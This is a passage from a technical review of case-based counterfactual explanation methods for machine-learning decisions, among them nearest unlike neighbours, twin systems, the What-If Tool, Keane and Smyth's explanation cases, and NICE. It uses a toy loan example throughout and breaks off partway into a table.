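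In the psychological experiments that Aryal and Keane review, people saw the changed factor as more of a cause after a counterfactual and less of one after a semi-factual. Semi-factuals can therefore discourage people from questioning an outcome. The statement about D is true, but an applicant who hears only that might give up, even though another two and a half years in her job would get her the loan.

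### Unlike neighbours as a warning sign

In KLEOR the unlike neighbour is only a means of finding another case. Earlier, Dasarathy (1995), in *Nearest unlike neighbor (NUN)*, used it to measure confidence in the decisions of nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a query the class of the stored cases closest to it. The user sets a threshold on this measure to determine whether a decision is acceptable. The intuition is that a query close to a differently classified case probably lies near a boundary, where a small error could change the decision. For a refused applicant, the same closeness means that a small change could lead to approval.

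It is not clear who first showed people an unlike neighbour as an explanation. Keane and Smyth group a 2003 study by Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey with work that used unlike neighbours mostly to indicate confidence, but Aryal and Keane cite it as an early counterfactual method. In *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, Warren, Smyth and Keane (2022) say that explanation is the more recent use, and they trace today's counterfactual algorithms to unlike neighbours in general.

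### Explaining a black box with cases

All of this is simplest when the system being explained itself reasons from cases. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, wanted to use cases to explain models that don't, such as neural networks. The usual approach was to train a decision tree or a set of rules to imitate the model, but a tree simple enough to read tends to be a poor imitation. A stored case is equally easy to read however complicated the model is. The difficulty is to find a relevant one, since a feature can matter a great deal for one query and not at all for another. Their system works as follows:

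1. It makes many variants of the query, changing one feature at a time. It adds a controlled amount of noise to a number and swaps a category for another one.
2. It asks the black box for a prediction for each variant.
3. It fits a linear model to these predictions, giving more weight to variants that are closer to the query. The coefficients show how strongly, and in which direction, each feature affects the prediction in that region.
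4. It searches the original training data for the query's nearest neighbour, using the sizes of the coefficients as feature weights.
5. It shows this case with a short text that ranks the important features and says how each notable difference between the two cases affects the outcome.

The toy lender's rule is linear, so step 3 would recover it exactly. With each feature divided by its range, the weights are 5 for income, 4 for debt and 10 for years employed. The weighted distance from the query is 2.5 for B and 2.3 for D. D replaces B as the nearest neighbour because it has the same number of years employed as the query.

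Nugent and Cunningham's example is a network that predicts blood alcohol. For a man of 79 kg who drank 9.9 units over 200 minutes, it predicted a level of 26. The system retrieved a man of 70 kg who drank 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a level of 21, and attributed his lower level to both the longer time and the smaller amount. For someone who had drunk nothing, the system listed the amount as the only important feature. Feature weights computed once for the whole dataset would not have shown this, because body weight and sex matter for everyone who has had a drink.

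The evidence for the system is thin, consisting of three sample explanations that Nugent and Cunningham themselves judge convincing. However, the idea behind steps 1 to 3 also appears in LIME, a popular explanation method from 2016. LIME perturbs the query and fits a local linear model, but it presents the feature weights instead of using them to find a case.

### Twin systems

Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, call such a pairing a twin system. A network predicts the price of a house, for example, and a case-based system explains the prediction by showing similar houses and their prices. Their definition has five parts:

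- the system combines a neural network with a case-based technique, because it has to be both accurate and interpretable;
- the two run as separate modules;
- they use the same dataset;
- a description of what the network has learned, typically a set of feature weights, feeds into the retrieval of cases;
- the network makes the predictions and the case-based module explains them.

This excludes many hybrids, such as those in which a network only supplies weights to a case-based system that makes the predictions itself. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results, read 90 papers in full and found 34 on true twins. Those 34 papers described 21 different systems.

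The earliest date from 1999. A group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology compared four ways of getting weights out of a network. One of them, "sensitivity", sets a feature to zero and averages the change in the prediction over the n training cases:

wₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ |f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ with feature k set to 0)|

The choice of weights can decide which case the person sees. On the toy lender's raw values, with D in the files, the sensitivity weights are 5.0 for income, 2.1 for debt and 2.0 for years employed. Years employed drops from first to last, mainly because its recorded values are small and setting them to zero changes little. With these weights, B is the nearest neighbour again. The lender's rule is the same in both calculations, so a person who sees only the retrieved case cannot tell how much of the explanation comes from the weighting.

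In 2021 Keane and colleagues widened the definition of a twin. The network now need only pass on its predictions, the case-based system can use these to adapt cases as well as retrieve them, and the explanation can be counterfactual or semi-factual. They give the example of a farmer whose system forecasts 23 tons of grass for next week. A factual explanation would be that a similar week two years ago yielded 22.5 tons. A counterfactual would be that twice the fertiliser would give 28 tons. On a farm where fertiliser makes no difference, a semi-factual would be that even twice the fertiliser would give 23 tons. Keane and Smyth's method counts as a twin under this definition, although Keane and colleagues admit that it is "getting by" with minimal information about the model.

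### From solving problems to explaining them

Case-based reasoning also supplied a way to judge a collection of cases as a whole. A case base's competence is the range of problems it can solve, and researchers have long used it to decide which cases to keep as a case base grows. The basic unit is the relation solves(c, c′), meaning that case c can be used to solve problem c′. Keane and Smyth replace it with explains(c, c′), meaning that c can be used to explain the outcome of c′. The explanatory competence of a case base C is then the share of its cases that some other case can explain:

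XP_Coverage(C) = |{c′ ∈ C : explains(c, c′) for some c ∈ C other than c′}| / |C|

Here, c explains c′ if the two have different outcomes and differ in at most two features. In the original toy case base, B and C differ only in income, so each explains the other. A differs from B in all three features and no case explains it, so the competence is 2/3. Adding D raises it to 1, because A and D have the same debt and so differ in at most two features.

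The query still has no explanation of this kind, because both approved cases differ from it in all three features. Full explanatory competence over the stored cases therefore doesn't guarantee an explanation for the next applicant. Keane and Smyth hold some cases back as queries to estimate how a method does on new applicants, and use adaptation to explain the queries that have no good partner.

A case base can also be good for prediction but poor for explanation. If approved and refused applicants form two tight, distant groups, nearest neighbours predict the outcome very well, but no applicant has a close counterpart with the opposite outcome. Pruning a case base to keep only the cases used for prediction may delete the pairs used for explanation.

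### Whether the cases reflect the model

Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon (2024), in their review *A Practical Exploration of the Convergence of Case-Based Reasoning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, are optimistic about the field. They consider case-based explanations transparent because the reasoning relies on concrete past instances. They report that counterfactual algorithms often retrieve and adapt unlike neighbours. They also credit the case-based approach with showing decision boundaries "without artificial scenarios", which is true of retrieval but not of adaptation. They present iSee, a platform that uses case-based reasoning to help developers choose an explanation method for their users. The difficulties they list are practical, such as selecting relevant cases and keeping the case base up to date.

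That is right for a system that reasons from past instances, but most models don't. Dodge (2022), in *Position: The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, argues that showing similar cases is sound only for nearest-neighbour and similar models, because for any other model it implies a structure that the model doesn't have. Nearest neighbours had no category of their own in a 2021 survey by Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, so at most the 3.3% of answers under "other" could refer to them.

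He adds that the same small step can change the decision near the boundary but not far from it, and that features missing from the data can distort every distance. Some explanations even contradict the label they are meant to support. In earlier work on predicting reoffending, Dodge and his co-authors found that in 16% of test cases, fewer than half of the people with identical features had that label.

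The best answer from the twin-system side came a year before Dodge's paper. Keane and colleagues measure similarity by multiplying each neuron's activity by the strength of its connection to the predicted class, rather than using an off-the-shelf distance. The resulting neighbours tend to have the same predicted class as the query, for similar reasons, and the case-based twin's predictions come closer to the network's. Keane and colleagues take this closer match as evidence that the twin has captured how the network decides.

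This only partly answers the complaint that the distance is unrelated to the model, because two systems can give the same answers and reach them differently. The technique also needs a neural network whose internals can be inspected, while the most common models in the Kaggle survey were linear models and decision trees or forests. Nugent and Cunningham's local weights work for any model but describe it more crudely.

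Dodge's objection is weaker against counterfactuals than against similar cases with the same outcome. One alternative he prefers is a counterfactual statement such as "if this person were aged 30 to 39, the model would predict reoffending", because it relates the person to the decision boundary. Once running the model on case A has shown that it approves the case, that approval is a fact about the model, however the model works inside. The distance affects only which approved applicant the program shows.

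## Returning the nearest stored case with a different outcome

The simplest instance-based method leaves the choice of applicant entirely to the distance. For each query, a program takes four steps:

1. Run the model on every stored case and note the outcome.
2. Keep the cases whose outcome differs from the query's.
3. Compute the distance from the query to each of these.
4. Return the closest one.

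In the toy loan example, the program returns case A, at a distance of 0.6. The applicant learns that she would have got the loan with an income of £40,000, a debt of £6,000 and four years in her job. All three features differ from her own, whereas the optimiser changed only one, at a distance of 0.25.

The first step takes one run of the model per case, but the lender only needs to repeat it when the model changes. After that, each query takes about n × m feature comparisons for n cases and m features. For 100,000 applicants with 20 features each, that is two million comparisons, which an ordinary computer does in a fraction of a second. Brughmans and colleagues give Belgian customs as an example of where speed matters. It processes about 9.5 declarations a second, and its officers check many high-risk ones every minute.

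An index can make the search faster still. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) puts the candidate cases in a k-d tree, which repeatedly splits them in two, each time by the value of one feature. The search can then skip any branch that lies further away than the nearest case found so far. The number of cases it checks typically grows only with the logarithm of n when there are a handful of features, but with dozens of features it can rarely skip a branch and checks most of the cases.

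### Why there is always an answer

If the model approves at least one stored case, every refused applicant has a counterfactual, because at worst the program returns that case. The counterfactual is certain to be valid, since the program has already run the model on it. Both points hold for any kind of model.

Extra conditions can remove the guarantee of an answer. CONFETTI, from *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2025), accepts a neighbour only if the model is confident enough about its class, and stops without an answer if no neighbour qualifies. Locking features has the same effect, since neither A nor C will do if the toy applicant cannot change her income. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2021) criticises searching only stored cases because it explores the possible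 inputs poorly, particularly when few cases satisfy the constraints.

Full coverage also means that the program returns a case when it probably shouldn't, since a query may be so unusual that even its nearest unlike neighbour has little in common with it. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* gives an example with handwritten digits, where the explanation for the test image with the highest epistemic uncertainty made no sense. It proposes withholding explanations when the training data contains too little similar data. That is sensible for a researcher, but a lender who must give reasons for every refusal can't withhold them in unusual cases.

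### Whose label counts

The best-known version of the method is part of the What-If Tool, which Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues describe in *The What-If Tool* (2019). NICE(none), the version of NICE that returns the neighbour without copying any values, is almost the same, but it searches different cases and scales the distance differently. The table also includes the recorded-outcome variant from *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*.

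| Method | Cases it searches | Numerical difference | Two different categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| What-If Tool | all cases with another predicted outcome | divided by the standard deviation | probability that two random cases share a value |
| NICE(none) | the same, but only if the recorded outcome agrees with the prediction | divided by the range | 1 |
| *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* | all cases whose recorded outcome differs from the query's prediction | plain Euclidean distance | – |

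Suppose a lender's model predicts who will repay, and the lender's files record who did. For a refused applicant, the What-If Tool finds the most similar person whom the model would approve, even if that person later defaulted. This explains the model's predictions, including its mistakes. Searching by the recorded outcome instead explains who has repaid, and may return someone the model would refuse. NICE(none) finds someone who repaid and whom the model would approve.

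The first and last versions both work for a refused applicant, because each returns somebody who would get the loan. A developer looking for errors may prefer the What-If Tool, since it can return a defaulter whom the model would approve, while NICE(none) filters such cases out.

The filter also gives some protection against mislabelled records. If a clerk has recorded a defaulter as having repaid but the model predicts default, NICE(none) skips the record, whereas a search by recorded outcome could return it. But a flexible model may have memorised the error during training, in which case its prediction matches the incorrect label and the filter keeps the record.

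Brughmans and colleagues also argue that the filter makes the neighbour more likely to remain a counterfactual if the lender trains a new model on the same data, because the model's predictions are more justified around correctly classified cases. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, generated counterfactuals for neural networks on four datasets and tested whether they still held under eight kinds of model change, such as a new architecture or a resampled training set. Counterfactuals from their nearest-neighbour baseline were about as far from the query as those from methods designed for robustness. They were nearly as robust on one dataset, but 12 to 18 percentage points less robust on the other three.

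So a counterfactual can come from a real record and still become invalid when the model changes. The benchmark did not compare neighbours with and without the correctness filter, so it does not settle the argument of Brughmans and colleagues. A stricter filter seems to help. RNCE, the method from *Interval Abstractions*, can restrict its search to stored cases that remain valid under every small change to the network's parameters. In the benchmark, at least 95% of its counterfactuals remained valid after each kind of change on each dataset.

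### How far away the neighbour is

Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, use "counterfactual distance" for the smallest distance between a query and any possible input with a different outcome. Stored cases are only some of the possible inputs, so the distance to the nearest unlike neighbour is an upper bound on the counterfactual distance.

The bound may be loose because the query is close to the boundary while the nearest approved applicants are well beyond it, or because there are hardly any approved applicants in that part of the data. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) accordingly treats the distance to the boundary and the distance to cases of the wanted class as two separate predictors of how hard a counterfactual is to find. Adding cases can tighten the bound but never loosen it, as long as the scaling stays the same.

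If the nearest stored case is much further from the query than the closest possible counterfactual, the user can be advised to change more than necessary. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023), in their paper on the R package *counterfactuals*, compared the What-If Tool's method with NICE and a genetic algorithm. The What-If method was the fastest and coped best with larger datasets, and its answers were plausible by design. However, its answers changed the most features and were the furthest from the query. Dandl and colleagues recommend the method when time is short and the dataset has few categorical features.

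### Counting good pairs in 20 datasets

The 20 datasets in which Keane and Smyth found so few good pairs came from the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers in case-based reasoning often use. They ranged in size from 150 irises to 9,291 blood-alcohol readings, and each contained between 7,500 and 19 million pairs of cases with different classes.

The blood-alcohol dataset had the largest share of good pairs, with 1.5% of all pairs differing in at most two features. The share was 0.3% in both the iris dataset and a dataset of congressional votes, and it rounded to zero in the other 17 datasets. The iris dataset has only four features, and 91% of its pairs differed in all four. In both credit datasets, 99.9% of pairs differed in more than four features.

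Much of this follows from the number of features. If two random cases have an even chance of agreeing on each feature, independently of the other features, 23% of pairs will differ in at most two out of seven features. With 20 features, only 0.02% will.

A query needs only one good partner, though. In the blood-alcohol data, 1.5% of 19 million pairs is about 285,000, or an average of roughly 60 good partners per case, although some may have none. The German credit data are less encouraging. The share of good pairs rounds to 0.0% of 177,000, which means fewer than 90 pairs, and these can involve at most 180 of the 914 applicants, or about a fifth.

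Exact matching makes good counterfactuals seem rarer than they are, because measurements almost never match exactly. Incomes of £30,000 and £30,001, for example, count as different. Keane and Smyth therefore also count values as matching if they are within a set tolerance of each other. With a tolerance of 0.02, just over 20% of the cases in a dataset of abalone (a kind of sea snail) have a good counterfactual. In a dataset on liver disorders, only 4% do with a tolerance of 0.025. In a second experiment on five datasets, with tolerances of 1–2%, the average was about 11%.

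A tolerance has its own drawback, because the differences it ignores can still affect the outcome. Suppose the toy lender treats values within 2% of a feature's range as equal. Ignored differences in all three features could then add up to 0.02 × (5 + 4 + 10) = 0.38 points, which is enough to get an applicant with a score of 5.2 approved. The explanation might attribute her neighbour's approval to one visible difference when the ignored ones would have been enough.

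### Sensitivity to the distance

The choice of distance measure affects which neighbour is returned at least as much as it affects an optimiser's answer. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists more than half a dozen distances used for counterfactuals and warns that the choice significantly affects the results.

Scaling by range is especially sensitive to extreme values. If a typing error in one stored income stretches the range from 50 to 1,000, A's distance from the toy query becomes 0.01 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.41, while C's becomes 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.40. The program now returns C, who earns £80,000, owes more than the applicant and has spent less time in the job. The standard deviation is much more stable. In a file of 10,000 applicants, the same error would raise the standard deviation of income only from 15 to about 18.

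The two methods also treat categorical features differently. HEOM always adds 1 to the distance for a change of category, whereas the What-If Tool adds 0.5 for a move from rented to owned housing if half of the applicants rent and half own, and 0.82 if nine in ten rent. The range of a numerical feature usually covers several standard deviations, so a change of category adds relatively little to the distance in the What-If Tool, and the neighbour it returns is more likely to have a different type of housing and similar numerical values.

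With images, the main question is which representation to measure distance in. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, compared distances measured on the outputs of different layers of a neural network. For each of 1,000 small photographs, they checked whether the nearest training image had the label the network predicted for the photograph. It did for 33% with the first layer and 88% with the last. Distances in the last layer are therefore much closer to the distinctions the network makes.

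The nearest neighbour can be confusing even when the distance measure is reasonable. Wexler and colleagues show a person from census data whom a neural network places in the lower income group. The nearest person in the higher group was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had capital gains of $0 instead of $3,411. It seems odd that someone with smaller gains would have a higher predicted income, especially since raising the first person's gains to $20,000 also moved them into the higher group. A plot of the prediction against capital gains showed that the network had learned to associate small gains with a low income and large gains with a high one, while zero, the value for 90% of people, was weak evidence of either. The neighbour drew attention to this pattern, but further tests were needed to separate the effect of capital gains from those of age and hours.

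### Unstable and repetitive answers

Two nearly identical applicants can get very different neighbours if each is slightly closer to a different stored case. Leofante and Potyka show that the problem also arises without stored cases. If the refused applicants fill a ball in feature space and everyone outside it gets a loan, two people just on either side of the centre have their nearest counterfactuals on opposite sides of the ball. No method that returns a single closest counterfactual can avoid this.

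Returning several counterfactuals can help. Leofante and Potyka prove that if a method returns every counterfactual at most ε further away than the closest one, a query's closest counterfactual will also be returned for any other query that has the same outcome and is less than ε/2 away. Such a list can be infinite if it includes any possible input, but the same proof works for stored cases, which keep the list finite. If the toy lender always shows every approved case at most 0.1 further away than the nearest, any refused applicant less than 0.05 from the query will also see A.

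The closest cases often resemble each other. Dandl and colleagues extended the What-If method to return several neighbours and asked for ten per query. Many of the ten were redundant, because another was at least as good on distance, sparsity and plausibility and better on one of them. Leofante and Potyka address this by building the list gradually and leaving out candidates that are too similar to those already on it. Returning several neighbours also discloses more real people's records than returning one.

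### Using the distance itself

The recent paper *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* uses uncertainty to decide what kind of explanation to show. When classes overlap near the query, it shows a counterfactual, because the nearest neighbour with a different outcome should be close and the change attainable. When the classes are well separated, it ranks the important features instead. On ten datasets, these neighbours were closer where classes overlapped more, with rank correlations between −0.45 and −0.89 for one measure of overlap. But that measure is based on the labels of nearby cases, so some of the correlation is built in. A measure based on a random forest gave weaker correlations, which were positive on two datasets.

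Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, use the distance to spot inputs unlike anything in the training data. Their score for an image is the average, over all classes y other than the predicted one, of

‖c_y − z‖ / ‖z − μ‖

where z is the output of the network's second-to-last layer for the image, c_y is the corresponding output for the nearest stored image of class y, and μ is the average output over the training set. A low score marks the image as unfamiliar, on the theory that networks tend to place unfamiliar inputs close to decision boundaries.

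They set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar images, then measured how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it accepted 13.8%, against 50.5% for the best of eight rival methods. On ImageNet-200 it accepted slightly fewer than the best rival (33.6% against 35.0%), but on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the best rival accepted fewer (23.8% against 29.5%).

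Stoica and colleagues expect a more precise search to improve the score, because a stored neighbour gives only a rough distance to the boundary. In their tests, NICE, which finds closer counterfactuals, did better than the plain neighbour on CIFAR-10 (25.8%) but clearly worse on CIFAR-100 (22.3%).

The neighbours can also show a person why an input looks suspicious. Stoica and colleagues trained a network on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and gave it an 8, which it classified as a 3. The nearest stored 2 was closer to the image than the nearest stored 3, and neither looked much like the 8.

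## Adapting pairs of stored cases that differ in few features

The nearest approved applicant often differs from the query in nearly every feature, so the explanation is long. Keane and Smyth get shorter explanations by looking for two stored applicants who are nearly alike but got different outcomes. The few features that differ between those two are probably the ones to change in the query.

### How the method works

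Keane and Smyth call such a pair an explanation case:

xc(c, c′) ⇔ outcome(c) ≠ outcome(c′) and c, c′ differ in at most two features

The features that the two cases in a pair share are the match features, and the others are the difference features. Values within a set tolerance of each other count as equal. Each pair supplies two explanation cases, because either member can stand in for the query.

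The program first compares all stored cases that have different outcomes and keeps the pairs that qualify. This can take billions of comparisons for a large file, but it only has to happen once. For each query p, the program then takes these steps:

1. Among the explanation cases whose first member has p's outcome, find the one whose first member, x, is closest to p. Call its other member x′.
2. Build a new instance p′ that has p's own values on the match features and x′'s values on the difference features.
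3. Run the model on p′. If the outcome differs from p's, p′ is a counterfactual with at most two changes.
4. If the outcome is the same, go through the other stored cases that have the outcome of x′, starting with those closest to p. Put each one's values for the difference features into p′ and run the model again.
5. Stop at the first change of outcome. If there is none, the query gets no explanation.

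Steps 2 and 3 are the "reuse" stage, and steps 4 and 5 are "revision".

In Keane and Smyth's drink-driving example, the man who drank six units in an hour and the one who drank them in an hour and a half form an explanation case, because they differ only in the time. Suppose a model puts a heavier man over the limit after 6.5 units in an hour on an empty stomach. The program changes his time to an hour and a half and keeps his weight, sex, empty stomach and 6.5 units. If the model still puts him over the limit, the program tries the times of other people who were under it, such as the woman who took three hours. It uses only her time, so her other differences from him don't appear in the explanation.

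Every value in the counterfactual comes from a real case, but the combination may not. The two cases in the pair share the match features, but the query may have different values for them. Temraz and Keane (2021), in *Solving the Class Imbalance Problem Using a Counterfactual Method for Data Augmentation*, describe a pair of 30-year-old female accountants, one refused a loan on $35,000 a year and the other granted it on $40,000. The query is a male teacher of the same age who earns $35,000, and his counterfactual takes the accountant's $40,000. If the lender requires a higher salary from teachers, running the model on the counterfactual will show that $40,000 is not enough. But running the model won't show whether the person described could exist. If the pair are women who differ in their number of pregnancies, and the query is a man, the result may be a pregnant man whom the model approves.

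### The toy loan

The toy case base has one usable pair, B (refused) and C (approved), which differ only in income. The program therefore keeps the query's debt (10) and years (2), and copies C's income (80). The resulting applicant scores 8.0 and gets the loan.

This explanation has one change instead of case A's three, but its distance is 1.0 instead of 0.6, and nobody in the data has this combination of values. It also requires a far higher income than necessary. An income of 55 would have been enough, but the program can only offer incomes that appear in the files.

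Keane and Smyth suggest running the revision stage even when reuse succeeds, in case another stored value gives a closer counterfactual. In this example, the only other approved income is A's 40, which gives a score of 4.0 and another refusal. If the files also contained an approved applicant with an income of 60, the distance would fall to 0.6.

The method can also fail when a good counterfactual exists. Suppose an applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 20 and no years employed. Copying C's income raises the score only to 4.0, and copying A's income gives a score of 0, so the program returns no counterfactual. Copying A's debt and years employed would have raised the score to 5.8 and led to approval with only two changes, but the pair B and C does not allow either feature to change.

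### Coverage in the 2020 experiment

Keane and Smyth tested the method on five datasets. They repeatedly held back 10% of the cases as queries and collected explanation cases from the rest. Good native counterfactuals gave an average coverage of about 11%. Reuse raised this to just over 40%, and revision raised it to just under 94%. In a wine dataset of 6,400 cases, coverage rose from 6% to almost 90% with only 559 explanation cases.

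Revision succeeded for about nine in ten of the queries for which reuse had failed. For those queries, the pair supplied only the choice of features, and the values came from another stored case. Keane and Smyth consider the choice of features the main contribution of the pairs. But their experiment doesn't show how good that choice is, because it has no control condition in which the program picks two features at random and then tries the same neighbours.

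They also compared distances, dividing the average distance of the new counterfactuals by that of the good native ones in the same dataset:

| Counterfactuals from | Average relative distance | Variation between datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | about 1.2 | about 1.55 for liver disorders |
| Revision | about 1.1 | below 1 in three of the five |
| Whichever is closer | below 1 | below 1 in all five |

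If three datasets were below 1 after revision and the average was 1.1, the other two must have averaged at least 1.25. The comparison is also a little unfair to the method, because the native distances come only from the few cases that have a good partner, while the synthetic counterfactuals are also generated for queries in sparser parts of the data.

### Using several pairs

Relying on a single pair has obvious drawbacks. If that pair yields nothing, the query gets no explanation, even when the next pair would have worked. The pair may also point to a feature that the person can't change. In Smyth and Keane's extension, published in 2022, the program therefore uses the k nearest explanation cases:

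1. Find the k explanation cases whose first members are closest to the query.
2. For each one, collect values for the difference features from its second member x′ and from nearby cases with the same outcome as x′.
3. Combine each set of values with the query's own values on the match features.
4. Keep the candidates for which the model gives the outcome of x′.

With k = 1 this is essentially the 2020 method, except that the extra values come from neighbours of x′ instead of neighbours of the query.

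The last step is stricter than the 2020 check, which accepted any change of outcome. Suppose a lender can approve an application, refuse it or refer it to a manager, and the pair consists of a refused and an approved applicant. If the new applicant gets a referral, the 2020 check accepts the result and the 2022 check rejects it. Smyth and Keane find it questionable to start from an approved case and end with a third outcome. With only two outcomes, the checks are the same.

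Case D, the refused applicant from the discussion of semi-factuals (income 45, debt 6, 2 years employed), shows what a second pair can add. D and A form an explanation case too, but B is slightly closer to the query than D is, so with k = 1 the program uses only B and C, and returns the income of 80. With k = 2 it also copies A's income of 40 and 4 years, which gives a score of 6.0 and an approval at a distance of only 0.4. (A earns less than D, so within the pair, income goes down on the way to approval. For the query it goes up. The method transfers values, not directions of change.)

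Smyth and Keane tested the extension on ten datasets with a gradient-boosted classifier. With a large enough k, coverage exceeded 80% in every dataset, and on average it nearly doubled compared with k = 1. The counterfactuals also involved about three times as many different features, though the share of features used varied widely, from 25–30% in the credit data to over 80% in the abalone data. The best k depended on the dataset, but values from 10 to 20 worked well in all ten. Finding the closest counterfactuals usually required a larger k than reaching the best coverage, so it is worth continuing the search after the first success.

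Relative distance fell to about a third, but this doesn't mean that the counterfactuals were three times closer. The 2022 measure is

relative distance = d(p, p′) / d(x, x′)

which divides by the distance within the pair that produced the counterfactual, and no longer by an average for the dataset. In the toy example, B and C are 0.9 apart, so the counterfactual at distance 1.0 scores 1.11. D and A are only 0.3 apart, so the much closer counterfactual at 0.4 scores 1.33, which is worse. The measure indicates whether a new counterfactual is as tight as the pair behind it. A person who has to make the change cares about the distance itself.

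### Why other tests found lower coverage

Brughmans and colleagues tested the 2020 method alongside NICE on 40 datasets, and it covered only 62.7% of queries for neural networks and 48.3% for random forests. They wrote their own implementation because no Python code was public, so differences between the programs may explain part of the gap, though there are other likely reasons.

The method can run short of pairs. Two of the 40 datasets have 100 and 168 numerical features, and two records with 100 measurements will hardly ever agree on 98 of them. Keane and Smyth acknowledge that the method can't explain anything without pairs, though all five of their datasets had some.

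The tolerance also affects how many pairs are available. According to Temraz and Keane, the 2020 experiment used a tolerance tailored to each dataset, chosen by varying it for each feature until classifications of the original data began to change and then picking a level that changed none. This partly addresses the concern that the ignored differences could have changed the outcome. It also probably yields more pairs than a single cautious tolerance for every dataset would.

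The number of classes also matters. The wine data have seven, so the 2020 check counted a change to any of the six other classes as a success. The datasets in the NICE tests all have two classes, so only one other class could count. Coverage also depended on the model, and on the same 40 datasets it was 14 percentage points lower for random forests than for neural networks.

Smyth and Keane's later experiment also suggests that 94% was a favourable result. If coverage nearly doubled on average when k increased, the single-pair version must have started far below 94%. That experiment used the stricter check and allowed at most twice as many explanation cases as queries, both of which would lower coverage. For new data, coverage between a half and two thirds seems a safer expectation for the single-pair method, and less if the data have many continuous features.

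### Is two the right limit?

In the category-learning experiments behind Keane and Smyth's limit, people preferred examples that differed in one feature over those that differed in several, unless they knew how the features depended on each other. This supports changing few features rather than many, but not a limit of exactly two. The exception also matters for loans, because most applicants know that income tends to rise with years of employment.

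AI researchers more often argue from working memory. Brughmans and colleagues cite findings that people can process five to nine pieces of information at once, which would allow a much looser limit. Keane and colleagues point to a later user study in which people preferred two or three differences. That result fits the limit reasonably well, but supports a limit of three differences as much as a limit of two.

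Smyth and Keane repeated their tests with a limit of three differing features and found similar trends, so the benefit of using several pairs doesn't depend on the exact limit. Another objection is that two features are far too few for an image or a time series, where a feature would be a single pixel or moment. For such data, they propose counting higher-level features that a model has extracted.

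Temraz and Keane also give a reason for preferring small differences that is unrelated to readers. They argue that when two cases agree on nearly everything, copying their difference is less likely to break the dependencies between the features that change and those that stay the same. In pilot runs on grass-growth data, pairs with three, four or five differences did not significantly improve predictions.

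Two feature differences are therefore a sensible default, but little evidence supports treating that number as a threshold. A lender who has to explain every refusal could start with two and allow a third only for applicants who would otherwise get no explanation.

### Making training data for rare classes

The same pairs can help to train models. In many datasets one class is far rarer than the other, as fraudulent card payments are, and a classifier can look accurate while missing most of the rare cases. A popular remedy, SMOTE, invents more of them by picking a rare case p and a rare neighbour m, and placing a new case at a random point on the line between them:

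new case = p + δ(m − p), with δ between 0 and 1

This can produce values that don't occur in reality. Temraz and Keane copy recorded values instead. In their example, a healthy cow and an ill one have the same breed, age and milk yield, and differ only in their health history. The program takes another healthy cow that has no such partner and finds that this pair is the nearest to her. It then combines the ill cow's health history with her other values to create a synthetic ill cow for the training data. The program repeats this for every case in the more common class that has no partner.

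Labelling the new cases is a weak point. Temraz and Keane note that the underlying model needs to verify the class of each new case, but that model already has trouble recognising the rare class.

They compared the method with SMOTE and five of its variants on 25 versions of ten datasets, whose common class was 1.9 to 82 times as large as the rare one. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random rare case above a random common one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

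| Classifier | Datasets (of 25) in which counterfactual pairs gave the highest AUC |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 21 |
| Nearest neighbours | 19 |
| Neural network | 16 |
| Logistic regression | 10 |

Some of the gains are suspiciously large. On a wine dataset with only 25 rare cases among 1,482, the random forest scored 0.81 without extra data and 0.999 with Temraz and Keane's method, while the best SMOTE variant reached 0.84. Temraz and Keane added the SMOTE methods' synthetic cases only to the training data, but they write of their own method that "this augmented dataset was then used for testing". If synthetic cases did end up in the test data, they would have inflated the scores, because cases made by copying the same few values are easy to recognise.

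In two of the abalone datasets, all four classifiers have the same scores to four decimal places with and without counterfactual pairs. The most likely explanation is that the program found no usable pairs and so added nothing. Temraz and Keane estimate that at least 5% of the common class must belong to a pair for the method to work, though they have not tested this systematically.

An earlier application to farming avoids the doubt about test data. Keane and colleagues report that a model that predicts grass growth on Irish dairy farms did badly in the hot, dry summer of 2018 because its records contained few comparable weeks. The researchers divided the records from 2013 to 2016 into normal and extreme weather, then used pairs with one case from each group to make more than 2,500 additional extreme cases. Adding these cases to the data significantly improved predictions for the disrupted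 months of 2018. Counterfactuals from the optimiser of Mothilal and colleagues did not bring a similar improvement.

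## Copying a neighbour's feature values one at a time

Keane and Smyth's method fails when its stored pairs point to the wrong features. Brughmans and colleagues' NICE algorithm needs no pairs. It copies feature values from the nearest unlike neighbour into the query, one at a time, until the model changes its decision. The resulting counterfactual combines the applicant's values with those of one other real person.

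### The algorithm

1. Find the stored case closest to the query among those that the model correctly assigns to the other class.
2. List the features in which this neighbour differs from the query.
3. For each feature on the list, make a candidate by copying that one value into the current instance. Run the model on each candidate and compute a reward.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest reward and take its feature off the list.
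5. If the model still gives the query's outcome, repeat from step 3 with this candidate as the current instance. Otherwise return it.

In the toy loan, the neighbour is case A (assuming that its record agrees with the lender's rule). If the reward is the gain in score, the search takes two rounds:

| Round | Copy A's income (40) | Copy A's debt (6) | Copy A's years (4) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
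| 1 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | keep the years; refused |
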